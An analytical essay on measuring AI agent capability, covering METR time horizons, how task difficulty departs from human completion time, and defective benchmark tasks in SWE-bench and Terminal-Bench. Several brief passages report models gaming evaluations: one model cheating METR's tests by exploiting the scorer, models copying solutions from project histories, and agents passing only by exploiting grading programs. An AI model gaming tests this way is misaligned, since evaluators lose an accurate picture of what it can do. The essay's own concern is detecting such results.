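OpenAI has data on tasks that METR did not choose. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for agents working alone on the company's research tasks, grouped by how long people would probably need:

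| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Tasks in the second group take people about twice as long as those in the first. Under METR's formula, the March results imply a slope of about 0.7 per doubling of task length and the October results about 0.46, compared with 0.6 in the o3 example. If we treat the first group as tasks of about 2.8 hours, the implied 50% horizon rose from roughly 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October. The longer tasks were harder at both dates, and agents improved on both groups.

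Two groups are too few to check the shape of the curve, and the times and success rates are estimates. Success also varied with the kind of work. In OpenAI's breakdown, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 35% of those that involved launching one.

### When tasks run out

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model solves and tasks it fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that harder tasks put an upper limit on the estimate. That limit becomes less certain as models solve more of the hardest tasks.

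METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53. The suite now has 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more, up from 14. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. Difficulty is therefore least reliably known for the longest tasks, which matter most for evaluating the newest models.

The table shows how the uncertainty has grown:

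| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

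The first five rows are METR's estimates from January 2026. METR corrected a calculation error in March, so its current figures for those models may differ somewhat. The estimate for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the one for Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert. If the estimate depended on those five tasks alone, with a slope of 0.6, solving three of them instead of two would make the horizon about 2.5 times longer. METR's estimates use the whole suite, but the shorter tasks add little information about a model that solves nearly all of them.

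The choice of tasks also affects the apparent rate of progress. For models released since 2023, METR's estimate of the doubling time was 165 days with the old suite and 131 days with the new one. The two estimates used slightly different sets of models, but METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be real or a statistical artifact.

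Even so, forecasts based on human time have recently been too low. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, extrapolated from the long-run trend, allowed for some acceleration, and predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours in February, and Cotra concluded in March that the forecast had been much too conservative. Horizons grew from a few minutes to several hours without stalling, which favors the single-scale account for software tasks of that length. If long tasks required an ability that AI systems lacked, growth should have stalled within that range.

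Nobody knows whether the same relationship holds for tasks that take people weeks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why it should, because the curve could become flat or steep beyond the longest task in the suite. Suppose a model has a horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6, and we want its chance of completing a one-month project. The answer depends on what happens after 30 hours, where METR's tasks end:

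| Difficulty beyond 30 hours | Chance of completing a one-month project |
|---|---|
| Stops rising | 37% |
| Keeps rising at the same rate | 12% |
| Rises twice as fast per doubling | 3% |

All three assumptions fit the results on tasks of up to 30 hours equally well. Human time ranks the unsolved project among the other tasks, but its distance from current ability still depends on which assumption is used. METR's choice of tasks adds to the uncertainty. METR acknowledges in its note on the method's limits that it mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within one or two years. Such a suite could leave out long tasks that require abilities models are further from acquiring.

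Some measurement problems remain even with longer tasks. In June 2026, METR could not produce a robust time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which Metavert presents as a case of a model cheating on the tests. A success achieved by exploiting the scoring program is weak evidence that the model could do the work, so METR has to review suspicious runs and sometimes rescore them.

METR published its next round of measurements in November 2026 as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. It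 also added more open-ended tasks, on which models did less well. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A program can score every task in the older suite, but people have to decide what counts as a success on a task like this one, even though timing people on it is no harder than before.

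## What human completion time leaves unexplained

METR's formula assigns the same difficulty to every task that takes people 30 minutes, but some of these tasks are much harder for AI systems than others. Someone forecasting AI performance on an unsolved task from its length alone needs to know how far a task's actual difficulty for AI can differ from the formula's estimate, and why. The task may be somewhat harder for AI than its length suggests, in which case general progress can make up the difference, or it may need an ability that isn't improving.

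Models tend to do unexpectedly badly on the same tasks, so the residuals are not just luck. Kwa and colleagues calculated how far each model's success on each task departed from what its time horizon predicted, then correlated these departures between models. The average correlation was 0.38, compared with about 0.7 for success itself. An order of difficulty that models share and human time only partly captures would produce such a correlation, but so would errors in the human times. If METR overestimated how long a task takes people, every model would do unexpectedly well on it.

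Nguyen and Fithian looked at sets of repeated attempts by one AI system at the same task. If task length alone determined the system's chance of success, about 60% of these sets would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. A 50% success rate at a given task length therefore mostly means that the system reliably solves about half of the tasks, rather than having an even chance on each.

### Typical tasks and random tasks

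Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, measured how much difficulty for AI varies among tasks that take people the same time. Moss used a Bayesian item response model, which combines the data with prior assumptions. In the model, each AI system has one ability, and each task has the difficulty expected for its length plus a deviation. Moss expressed the deviations as multiples of human time, so a task with a multiple of 5 is as hard for AI as an average task that takes people five times as long. A sizable proportion of METR's tasks had multiples of about 22.

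This spread matters little for the 50% horizon but a great deal for the 80% horizon. Imagine that a third of the tasks at every length are average for AI, a third are 3 units easier on the logistic scale, and a third are 3 units harder:

| Tasks | Success at the 50% horizon | Success where average tasks reach 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | 95% | 99% |
| Average | 50% | 80% |
| Harder | 5% | 17% |
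| All together | 50% | 65% |

At the 50% horizon, higher success on the easier tasks offsets lower success on the harder ones. At the shorter length in the last column, success on the easier tasks can barely rise any further, while the system still fails most of the harder ones. A system that solves a task of average difficulty 80% of the time therefore solves a randomly chosen one only 65% of the time. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling of human time, tasks would have to be about five times shorter still for success on a random task to reach 80%.

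Moss found a larger gap in METR's data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of about 21 minutes for average tasks and 0.8 minutes for random ones, while METR had reported about 15 minutes. The figure for random tasks is the relevant one for someone who knows only an unsolved task's length.

Two people involved in METR's work replied. One of them, Thomas Kwa, the lead author on METR's study, pointed out that METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task, including the unusually hard ones, so its horizons should be close to those for random tasks. Moss conceded that METR had not calculated a horizon for average tasks, but doubted that its curve gave the one for random tasks either. Kwa also couldn't see why Moss's horizon for random tasks was so low. For a model that was probably Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's horizons were about 110 minutes for average tasks and 5 minutes for random ones, while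 METR's was 42 minutes.

Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed that random tasks are the right basis, but his Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected the difference came from the human completion times. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the times in the current suite are estimates. Barry recalled hearing that where METR had both an estimate and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. He handled the estimated times separately, whereas Moss treated all times as exact, so any error in a time counted as a difference in difficulty for AI.

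The spread is real, but its size is uncertain because some of it is timing error and some may come from defective tasks. Even if Moss's estimate is right, the effect on long-range forecasts is modest. Using random tasks instead of average ones delays the forecast date for completing one-month tasks at 80% reliability by 11 to 20 months, depending on the assumed trend. The choice of trend matters about as much, and Moss found that the data fit steady exponential growth and accelerating growth equally well.

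### What a success curve can reveal about failure

One explanation for failures on long tasks fits the single-scale account especially well. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute a person would need for the task. Its 50% horizon h is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay, and its chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/h). An agent that completes a day's work half the time would complete two days' work a quarter of the time.

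On this view, long tasks are harder only because they offer more opportunities to fail, like the exercise made of ten additions, so an agent that fails less often per minute will complete longer tasks. Ord's curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve did, with one fewer parameter. It implies that the 80% horizon is 32% as long as the 50% horizon. METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 15 minutes and its 50% horizon at 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%.

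Human success rates did not follow the same curve, falling more slowly as tasks got longer. METR's contractors succeeded half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that combining results from strong and weak contractors had distorted the curve.

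Gus Hamilton then fitted a more flexible curve in which the failure rate, or *hazard*, can rise or fall during a task. For leading AI models, the hazard appeared to fall. Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped the assumption of a constant rate. With a falling hazard, an agent that got through the first hours of a long task would become less likely to fail in the next.

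But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can create the same appearance. In this example, the hazard is constant within every task. Half of the tasks are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 8 hours:

| Human time | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | Overall success | Square of the previous overall figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 25% | 92% | 58% | |
| 2 hours | 6% | 84% | 45% | 34% |
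| 4 hours | 0.4% | 71% | 36% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 0% | 50% | 25% | 13% |

If every task had the same constant hazard, doubling the length would square the chance of success, as in the last column. Overall success falls more slowly because successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the easy half. Someone who saw only the overall figures would wrongly conclude that agents become more reliable as they work through a task.

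Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that any curve of METR's form can come from a mixture of constant-hazard tasks, provided the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Most of METR's models meet this condition. The same curve can also come from tasks in which the hazard rises, so testing more tasks would make the curve more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

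Repeated runs can help show whether the hazard changes within a task. If it is constant within each task, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. In the example, two runs at a one-hour task both succeed 6% of the time on hard tasks and 84% on easy ones, or 45% overall, which matches the two-hour row. If the hazard falls, a single task with the same chance of success would be more than twice as long, and if it rises, less than twice as long.

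Zhao applied this test to METR's individual runs and found no clear case of a falling hazard. For the five leading models in METR's original data, the evidence favored a rising hazard. Zhao also cites an analysis of how much shorter tasks must be for four runs in a row, rather than one, to succeed half the time. If the hazard were constant, they would have to be four times shorter, but they only had to be about 2.3 times shorter, so an agent that succeeds once at a task will probably succeed again.

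The finding of rising hazards is less certain. In METR's newer data, it disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao kept only the tasks with measured human times. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a long task is like a short one that goes on for longer. If difficulty for AI grows faster than human time, the data would look the same as if hazards were rising. Distinguishing these two explanations would require running agents on shorter and longer versions of the same task.

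The half-life account is therefore incomplete for unsolved tasks. Whether an agent fails depends heavily on the particular task, not only on how long it takes a human. This could be because human time is only a rough measure of difficulty on a single scale, or because some tasks require an ability the agent lacks. Researchers have to examine the tasks themselves to choose between these explanations.

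### Messy tasks

Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents struggled without clear feedback. Two of the hardest tasks for their length involved guessing a hidden function when each probe carried a penalty. The researchers listed 16 "messiness" factors that they expected to matter in real work and to affect AI performance. These include having no way to check an answer, an environment that changes by itself, a resource that can run out, and an opponent that exploits mistakes. A task's messiness score is the number of factors it has.

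Each additional point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length predicted. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not. Yet between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks shorter than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and the less messy half of the tasks, and the researchers found no plateau in the messier half.

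These equal gains favor the view that messier tasks are harder by a fixed amount on the same scale. If general progress raises success on less messy tasks from 27% to 73%, success on tasks half a unit harder should rise almost as much, from 18% to 62%. If a third of the messier tasks instead need an ability that isn't improving, success on messier tasks would rise only from 18% to 49% and couldn't exceed 67% until that ability improves. If most of them need it, success would barely rise.

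The sample supports this conclusion only for moderately messy tasks. The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, whereas the researchers estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR's later task of designing new tests for AI systems is probably closer to that range, and staff judged none of the submissions useful. The suite also had few short tasks with high messiness scores, which makes it hard to separate the effect of messiness from that of length.

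Adding up the factors can also hide a lack of progress on one of them. If models got better at coping with 15 factors but not the sixteenth, they could still appear to improve equally on tasks with high and low combined scores, especially if few tasks had the sixteenth factor. Kwa and colleagues chose factors they thought troubled the models of the time, so the penalty per point may not hold for later models.

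Making a task messier can even help a model. One METR task involved finding a fact in a collection of documents. The researchers replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones and removed the name of the report containing the answer from the instructions. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions called the report the "AR report" although the file was named "ARA report", so o1 often searched for the exact name, found nothing and guessed, whereas it searched more widely when it had no name to look for.

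### Who was timed

Human completion time depends on who does the task. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers to fix the same issues, and the contractors' times were the better guide to AI performance. One issue required simple comments in ten files. Maintainers needed less than five minutes, a contractor needed 93, and three AI models failed every time in about 30 runs.

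However, the contractors often had difficulty because they didn't know the tools, while the models knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of the project. Contractor times may therefore predict AI success on these issues partly by coincidence.

How much slower contractors are than engineers who know the code varies from task to task. If the factor were constant, using contractors' times would lengthen all horizons by the same proportion and leave the growth rate unchanged. For SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, annotators estimated how long an engineer who knew the code would need. METR had contractors do four of the issues rated at under 15 minutes, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. On two issues rated at one to four hours, they took two to three hours, which was within the estimate.

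The annotators' times thus make the easiest issues look too short, which lowers the horizons of weaker models most. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 6.4 minutes on METR's own tasks, whereas o1 had horizons of 51 and 39 minutes. Horizons appeared to double every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models released in 2024, and some of that apparent speed comes from whose times were used.

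### Other kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks and to data on self-driving cars. For science questions, contest mathematics and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. For operating a computer through its screen or a web browser, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. A factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, so at one doubling every four months, computer use was about two years behind as of March 2025.

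A constant lag is another sign of an offset, although it could also arise if developers were improving a separate ability at the same pace. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the two computer-use benchmarks, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which looks like a narrow weakness. But models also did badly on the other benchmark, which also gave them the text and structure of each web page. For many benchmarks, METR had only overall scores and assumed that success fell with human time as steeply as in its own suite, so its horizon estimates for those benchmarks could be quite inaccurate.

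Self-driving improved more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. METR estimated this with a different method, using data on Tesla's driving software. That software is not a language model, so its slower progress is weak evidence about which abilities language models lack.

Some measures of task size barely predict success. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR also ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions about videos in which annotators had marked the relevant parts. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the true effect could have been zero. METR suspects that a longer video doesn't require more reasoning steps, since the question stays about the same length. A person can also skip through a video, so its length is a poor measure of how long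 the task takes a person.

METR left a benchmark out of its main comparison if, for most models, the odds of failure rose less than 1.28-fold with each doubling of human completion time. The published trends therefore come from kinds of work where human time predicts success reasonably well, or where METR had to assume that it does.

### A flatter curve for job tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, 2026) tested the relationship on a much wider range of work. The researchers had 41 language models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, respond to 12,078 examples of 6,648 occupational tasks listed by the US Department of Labor. Workers experienced in the relevant occupation made 60,845 evaluations of the responses. In the July 2026 version of the paper, 60% of responses were good enough to use without edits.

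Success fell by only 6.6 percentage points when human time increased tenfold. In 11 of the 22 job families, the researchers could not distinguish the decline from zero. The table converts the slopes to a common unit:

| Data | Increase in the odds of failure per doubling of human time |
|---|---|
| METR's suite, average for individual models | 1.8-fold |
| METR's suite, as Mertens and colleagues re-estimated it | 1.4-fold |
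| METR's cut-off for a meaningful horizon | 1.28-fold |
| Job tasks, all models | 1.08-fold |
| Job tasks, computer and mathematical occupations | 1.09-fold |

The re-estimated figure for METR's suite is lower than the average for individual models, probably because it comes from one curve for weak and strong models together. Job tasks would not have a meaningful time horizon by METR's cut-off. The curve for job tasks is so flat that a small gain in success looks like an enormous gain in task length. Raising the success rate from 60% to 70% multiplies the length of task completed at a given success rate by about 40, compared with 1.7 at METR's average slope. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates.

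The studies differ in most other respects too:

| | METR | MIT FutureTech |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Software and research tasks in a working computer environment | Written scenarios of about 150 words, which GPT-5 generated from job descriptions |
| Selection | Tasks that people can complete and a program can score | Tasks on which GPT-4 expected AI to save at least 10% of the time, with all necessary information in the prompt |
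| What the AI does | Acts in many steps, using tools | Writes one response of up to 700 words |
| Success | Passes a program's check | A worker thinks a manager would accept the response without edits |
| Human time | Measured for most tasks | Estimated by the worker |

Mertens and colleagues checked several possible explanations for the flatter slope. METR's suite includes tasks that take seconds, but its slope stayed almost as steep without the shortest ones. The curves for individual models were mostly just as flat, so combining models was not the cause. Errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten the curve, but in a simulation the typical error had to be 5.5-fold to account for the whole difference, which the researchers consider implausible. Subject matter alone is an unlikely cause, because the slope for computer and mathematical occupations was nearly as flat as the overall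 one.

How well human completion time predicts AI failure probably depends on the kind of work. A program with one serious bug fails its test, and a longer program has more places for one. A long memo, though, can contain a weak paragraph and still be usable. If failures in METR's tasks come from chains of steps that all have to succeed, and job tasks have fewer such chains, human time will predict failure much better in METR's suite than in job tasks.

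Task selection probably contributes too. A real 20-hour project may require finding information, talking to colleagues and revising several drafts. The study's scenarios supply the information in advance and ask for a single written answer, which removes much of what makes long projects difficult. The estimated time may still include work that a 700-word response doesn't require.

Scoring could have a large effect too. The researchers argue that noise in the evaluations is unlikely to bias their results much, but wrong yes-or-no judgments do flatten a curve. If workers accept 80% of good responses and 40% of bad ones, a true fall in success from 90% to 30% appears as a fall from 76% to 52%. When METR had people score solutions to its own software issues, scores by different maintainers correlated at about 0.9, but those by different contractors correlated at only 0.5 to 0.6. The researchers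 don't report how often their workers would have agreed about the same response.

A flat curve means that human time is a poor measure of difficulty for these tasks, but the tasks could still have the same order of difficulty for different AI systems, based on something else. Newer models outperformed older ones by about the same amount at every task length, and by similar amounts in most job families. This fits the single-scale account. However, the researchers had used GPT-4 and GPT-5 to screen out tasks that a text model could not usefully attempt, so tasks requiring an ability the models lacked were unlikely to enter the sample.

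## Defective tasks and selection among those still unsolved

Even when few of a benchmark's tasks are defective, those tasks can account for most of a strong system's failures. A forecaster therefore has to set aside tasks with wrong answer keys or unfair tests before asking whether the remaining unsolved tasks are harder versions of solved ones or require a different ability.

### Why defects gather among the last failures

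Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 1,000 tasks are broken, so that no solution passes. As systems improve, they fail fewer of the 980 sound tasks but continue to fail all 20 broken ones:

| Sound tasks solved | Sound tasks failed | Broken share of all failures | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 490 | 4% | 49.0% |
| 90% | 98 | 17% | 88.2% |
| 98% | about 20 | about half | 96.0% |
| 99.5% | about 5 | 80% | 97.5% |

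Between the last two rows, the system eliminates three quarters of its failures on sound tasks, but its score rises by only 1.5 percentage points. Someone who assumed every task was sound would see progress stall on the last few tasks, as if those tasks needed an ability the system lacked.

Physics questions show the same concentration. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a large set of expert-written academic questions. The 99 were chosen for their format and their need for multi-step reasoning, not because models failed them. Sixteen had reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible.

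*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined only failures. On three benchmarks drawn from public exercises and exams, physicists reviewed 152 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed in every attempt. They attributed 148 of the apparent failures to the question, the reference answer or the grading program, and four to the model. In one case, the grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

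### Two audits of SWE-bench Verified

To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 software issues for defects and kept 500 that seemed clear and fairly tested. By February 2026, the best score had risen only six points in six months, to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks had caused the slowdown.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138, or 82 tasks:

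| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function by a name that the task description never mentions |
| Tests check for extra features | 18.8% | The original code change fixed three problems, but the description covers only one |
| Other | 5.1% | |

If no system could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, not far above the record at the time. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software.

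To look for more such leaks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced the fix for one task, including its line numbers, when given only the task's identification code.

Leaked solutions make defective tasks even more misleading. If a model has memorized the fix for a broken task, the task changes from failed to solved in a response matrix, just as it would if the model had gained a missing ability.

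In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) had estimated for Epoch AI that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was invalid. Much of the difference from OpenAI's 59.4% arises because OpenAI counted only the tasks o3 struggled with. The 82 flawed tasks OpenAI found are 16.4% of all 500, not counting any flaws in the 362 tasks it didn't audit.

Brand and Denain examined 40 of the 85 issues that none of the five best submissions had solved, looking for unclear descriptions or overly restrictive tests, and judged 14 invalid. At that rate, the invalid issues among all 85 would make up about 6% of the benchmark, or 10% if the rate also holds for issues that only one or two submissions had solved.

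Their criteria were deliberately harsh. They rejected an issue that mentioned negative hours because its tests also covered negative minutes, so more lenient standards don't explain why they found fewer defects. OpenAI's procedure had more chances to catch a flaw, since a report from any one of six engineers triggered a second check. The two audits also covered different tasks, and finding 14 invalid issues out of 40 is compatible with a true rate from about 22% to 51%. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

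### Broken tasks that systems pass

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of those tasks broken. Engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken, or about a third of the public tasks.

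Yet the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The top model failed about 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers called broken. Some had tests so weak that incomplete work could pass, which the engineers considered the main problem in about 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark. Models may have passed others by guessing what the tests checked for or by remembering the solution. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

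The defects that auditors find depend on which tasks they examine. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, found that weak tests were the most common fault. An audit of failures alone would have missed most of these, because weak tests let wrong solutions pass. The audit also found a task whose tests require the wrong answer. The software's developers had once written an "is not one of" check that behaved like "is one of", and the tests still pass only code that repeats the mistake.

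### Real and apparent hardness in Terminal-Bench

Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, had far more information about each failure. They studied the production records of Terminal-Bench 3, which cover 639 scored tasks and 28,801 runs, including runs of the task authors' own solutions and runs in which agents were told to pass by any means available. No agent had honestly passed 125 of the tasks. The researchers applied a series of checks to each one and stopped at the first that applied:

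| Check | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The author's own solution fails | 14 |
| Infrastructure problems caused at least half of the failures | 8 |
| An agent can pass only by exploiting the grading program | 4 |
| The author's solution passed every time it was run | 78 |
| The records don't show whether the task can be solved | 21 |

A leaderboard shows 0% for a task whether agents worked on it at length and failed or barely started. In one of the 78 tasks, agents failed 33 times, and half of those attempts used more than 275,000 tokens. In one of the eight tasks with infrastructure problems, all 18 attempts ended before the agent had done any substantial work.

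The 78 are the best candidates for tasks that are hard for a good reason, but the evidence for many of them is weak. Only 25 had a reference solution that passed at least twice. Even when a grading program accepts its author's solution, it can reject other correct ones. Agents may also have failed for reasons unrelated to the intended difficulty. In some runs, they spent most of their time installing software or resolving package conflicts.

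Terminal-Bench's reviewers also rejected or closed 555 submissions, and they could not have identified the defective ones from pass rates alone. Agents passed ambiguous tasks 17% of the time on average and broken or unstable ones 18%, rates that a sound but difficult task could easily have. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) describes task writers who start with a task that agents can solve and delete words from the instructions until the agents fail. In Bercovich's experience, fixing a bug in a task sometimes changes it from very hard to very easy.

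The number of tokens a successful run uses is more informative than the pass rate. Among tasks that agents had passed at least once, the successful run with the fewest output tokens used a median of 24,829 on rarely solved tasks and 12,388 on often solved ones. The rarely solved tasks may therefore just need more work, which would fit the single-scale account. But the runs used different models and setups, and the comparison leaves out tasks that no agent solved.

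### Using item response models to find bad items

Few benchmarks come with production records like these, but many come with a response matrix. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used one with 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. In most of the items, the model had to pick the better of two or more responses, and the rest were multiple-choice questions. They used a four-parameter model:

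P = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b))

The new parameter d is a ceiling, the chance that an arbitrarily strong system gives the answer in the key. For a sound item, d should be close to 1. If the key is wrong, stronger systems are less likely to match it.

Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and flagged it if the second fit was better. Of the 874 flagged items, 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the others. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding those with no single best answer, 95% had a wrong key. In one, Marin and Nancy each eat four apples a day, and the question is how many they eat in 30 days. The key is 150, but the correct answer, 240, is not among the options.

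GPT-5.4 made the judgments behind these percentages after reading other models' arguments for and against each answer key. It may therefore share mistakes with the models that disagreed with the key. Removing GPT-5.4's own answers from the matrix barely changed the ranking, but this does not rule out errors that many models share.

The statistical model excluded items on which every generative model gave the same answer, so Land and Bikel inspected by hand the 27 that all the generative models failed. They judged 22 to have the wrong key and the other five to be matters of taste, which left no sound but difficult items. This finding probably doesn't extend to open-ended tasks. When an item has two options, models that don't know the answer should get it right about half the time, so failure by over 100 models suggests that something is leading them to choose the other option. On an open-ended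 task, difficulty alone can cause every model to fail.

Models can also move away from an answer as they improve when the answer key is correct. The method flagged six questions from GPQA Diamond whose answers two experts had independently confirmed. Weaker models guessed, while stronger ones converged on the same plausible wrong option. If the experts are right, general progress made models worse at these questions. The response matrix alone cannot distinguish such questions from ones with wrong keys.

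Methods of this kind can also remove evidence for the separate-dimension account. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) used response patterns to direct expert reviewers to suspicious questions in nine benchmarks, and up to 84% of those questions were faulty. Their method assumes that a benchmark measures one ability, so a sound question that needs a different ability can look faulty. Hardy and colleagues count questions that need skills outside the intended subject as one of four kinds of bad question. If benchmark makers delete every question that doesn't fit without reading it, the remaining questions will fit a single scale because of how they were chosen.

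### Coding tasks and the complexity of their solutions

If sound tasks lie on one scale, some measurable feature might explain their order. In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tested whether models fail more often when the correct program is more complex. They gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, one attempt at each of 865 tasks from four coding benchmarks. On 114 of the tasks, all six models failed.

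The researchers measured the length, branching, nesting depth and several other features of each correct solution. These features were clearly related to failure only on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, where a single feature explained up to 32% of the variation. The relationship was weak and statistically uncertain on BigCodeBench-Hard, which supplied 76 of the 114 tasks. Two easier benchmarks provided little evidence either way, because every model solved most of their tasks.

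The researchers then read the failed solutions and found flawed or incomplete algorithms in 67 tasks, confusion with a more familiar problem in 45, formatting mistakes in 42 and mishandled special cases in 29, with some tasks in more than one group. In one task about nested brackets, every model instead solved the better-known problem of checking whether brackets are balanced. This error resembles those on edited riddles and could be a shared weakness. The formatting failures are less informative, since a model with the right algorithm can still fail by omitting quotation marks around a number.

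Many BigCodeBench-Hard tasks also combined vague instructions with strict tests. Llama 3.3 70B had the fewest failures on this benchmark, although it was among the weakest models on the other three. It often won by following instructions literally. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4 skipped two reserved network addresses, as programmers normally do, and failed because the tests expected every address. Some of Llama's lead therefore came from how the tasks were written rather than from a separate ability.

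### Selecting tasks that current models fail

Benchmark makers often discard the tasks that current models solve, to leave room for progress. This makes the remaining tasks look unusual for those models, even if a single scale of difficulty and some luck explain every result.

Suppose 1,000 sound tasks follow the Rasch model exactly. Model A has a 90% chance on each of 500 easy tasks and a 30% chance on each of 500 hard ones. Model B is equally able, and model C is weaker, with chances of 70% and 10%. The benchmark's makers run model A once and keep the tasks it fails, which on average are 50 easy ones and 350 hard ones:

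| Model | All 1,000 tasks | The 400 tasks that A failed |
|---|---|---|
| A, original run | 60% | 0% |
| A, new run | 60% | 37.5% |
| B | 60% | 37.5% |
| C | 40% | 17.5% |

On the selected tasks, A's original run scores lower than a weaker model does. If B comes out a month later, its 37.5% looks like a breakthrough on tasks A had failed, although the two models are equally capable. Running A again would reveal the mistake.

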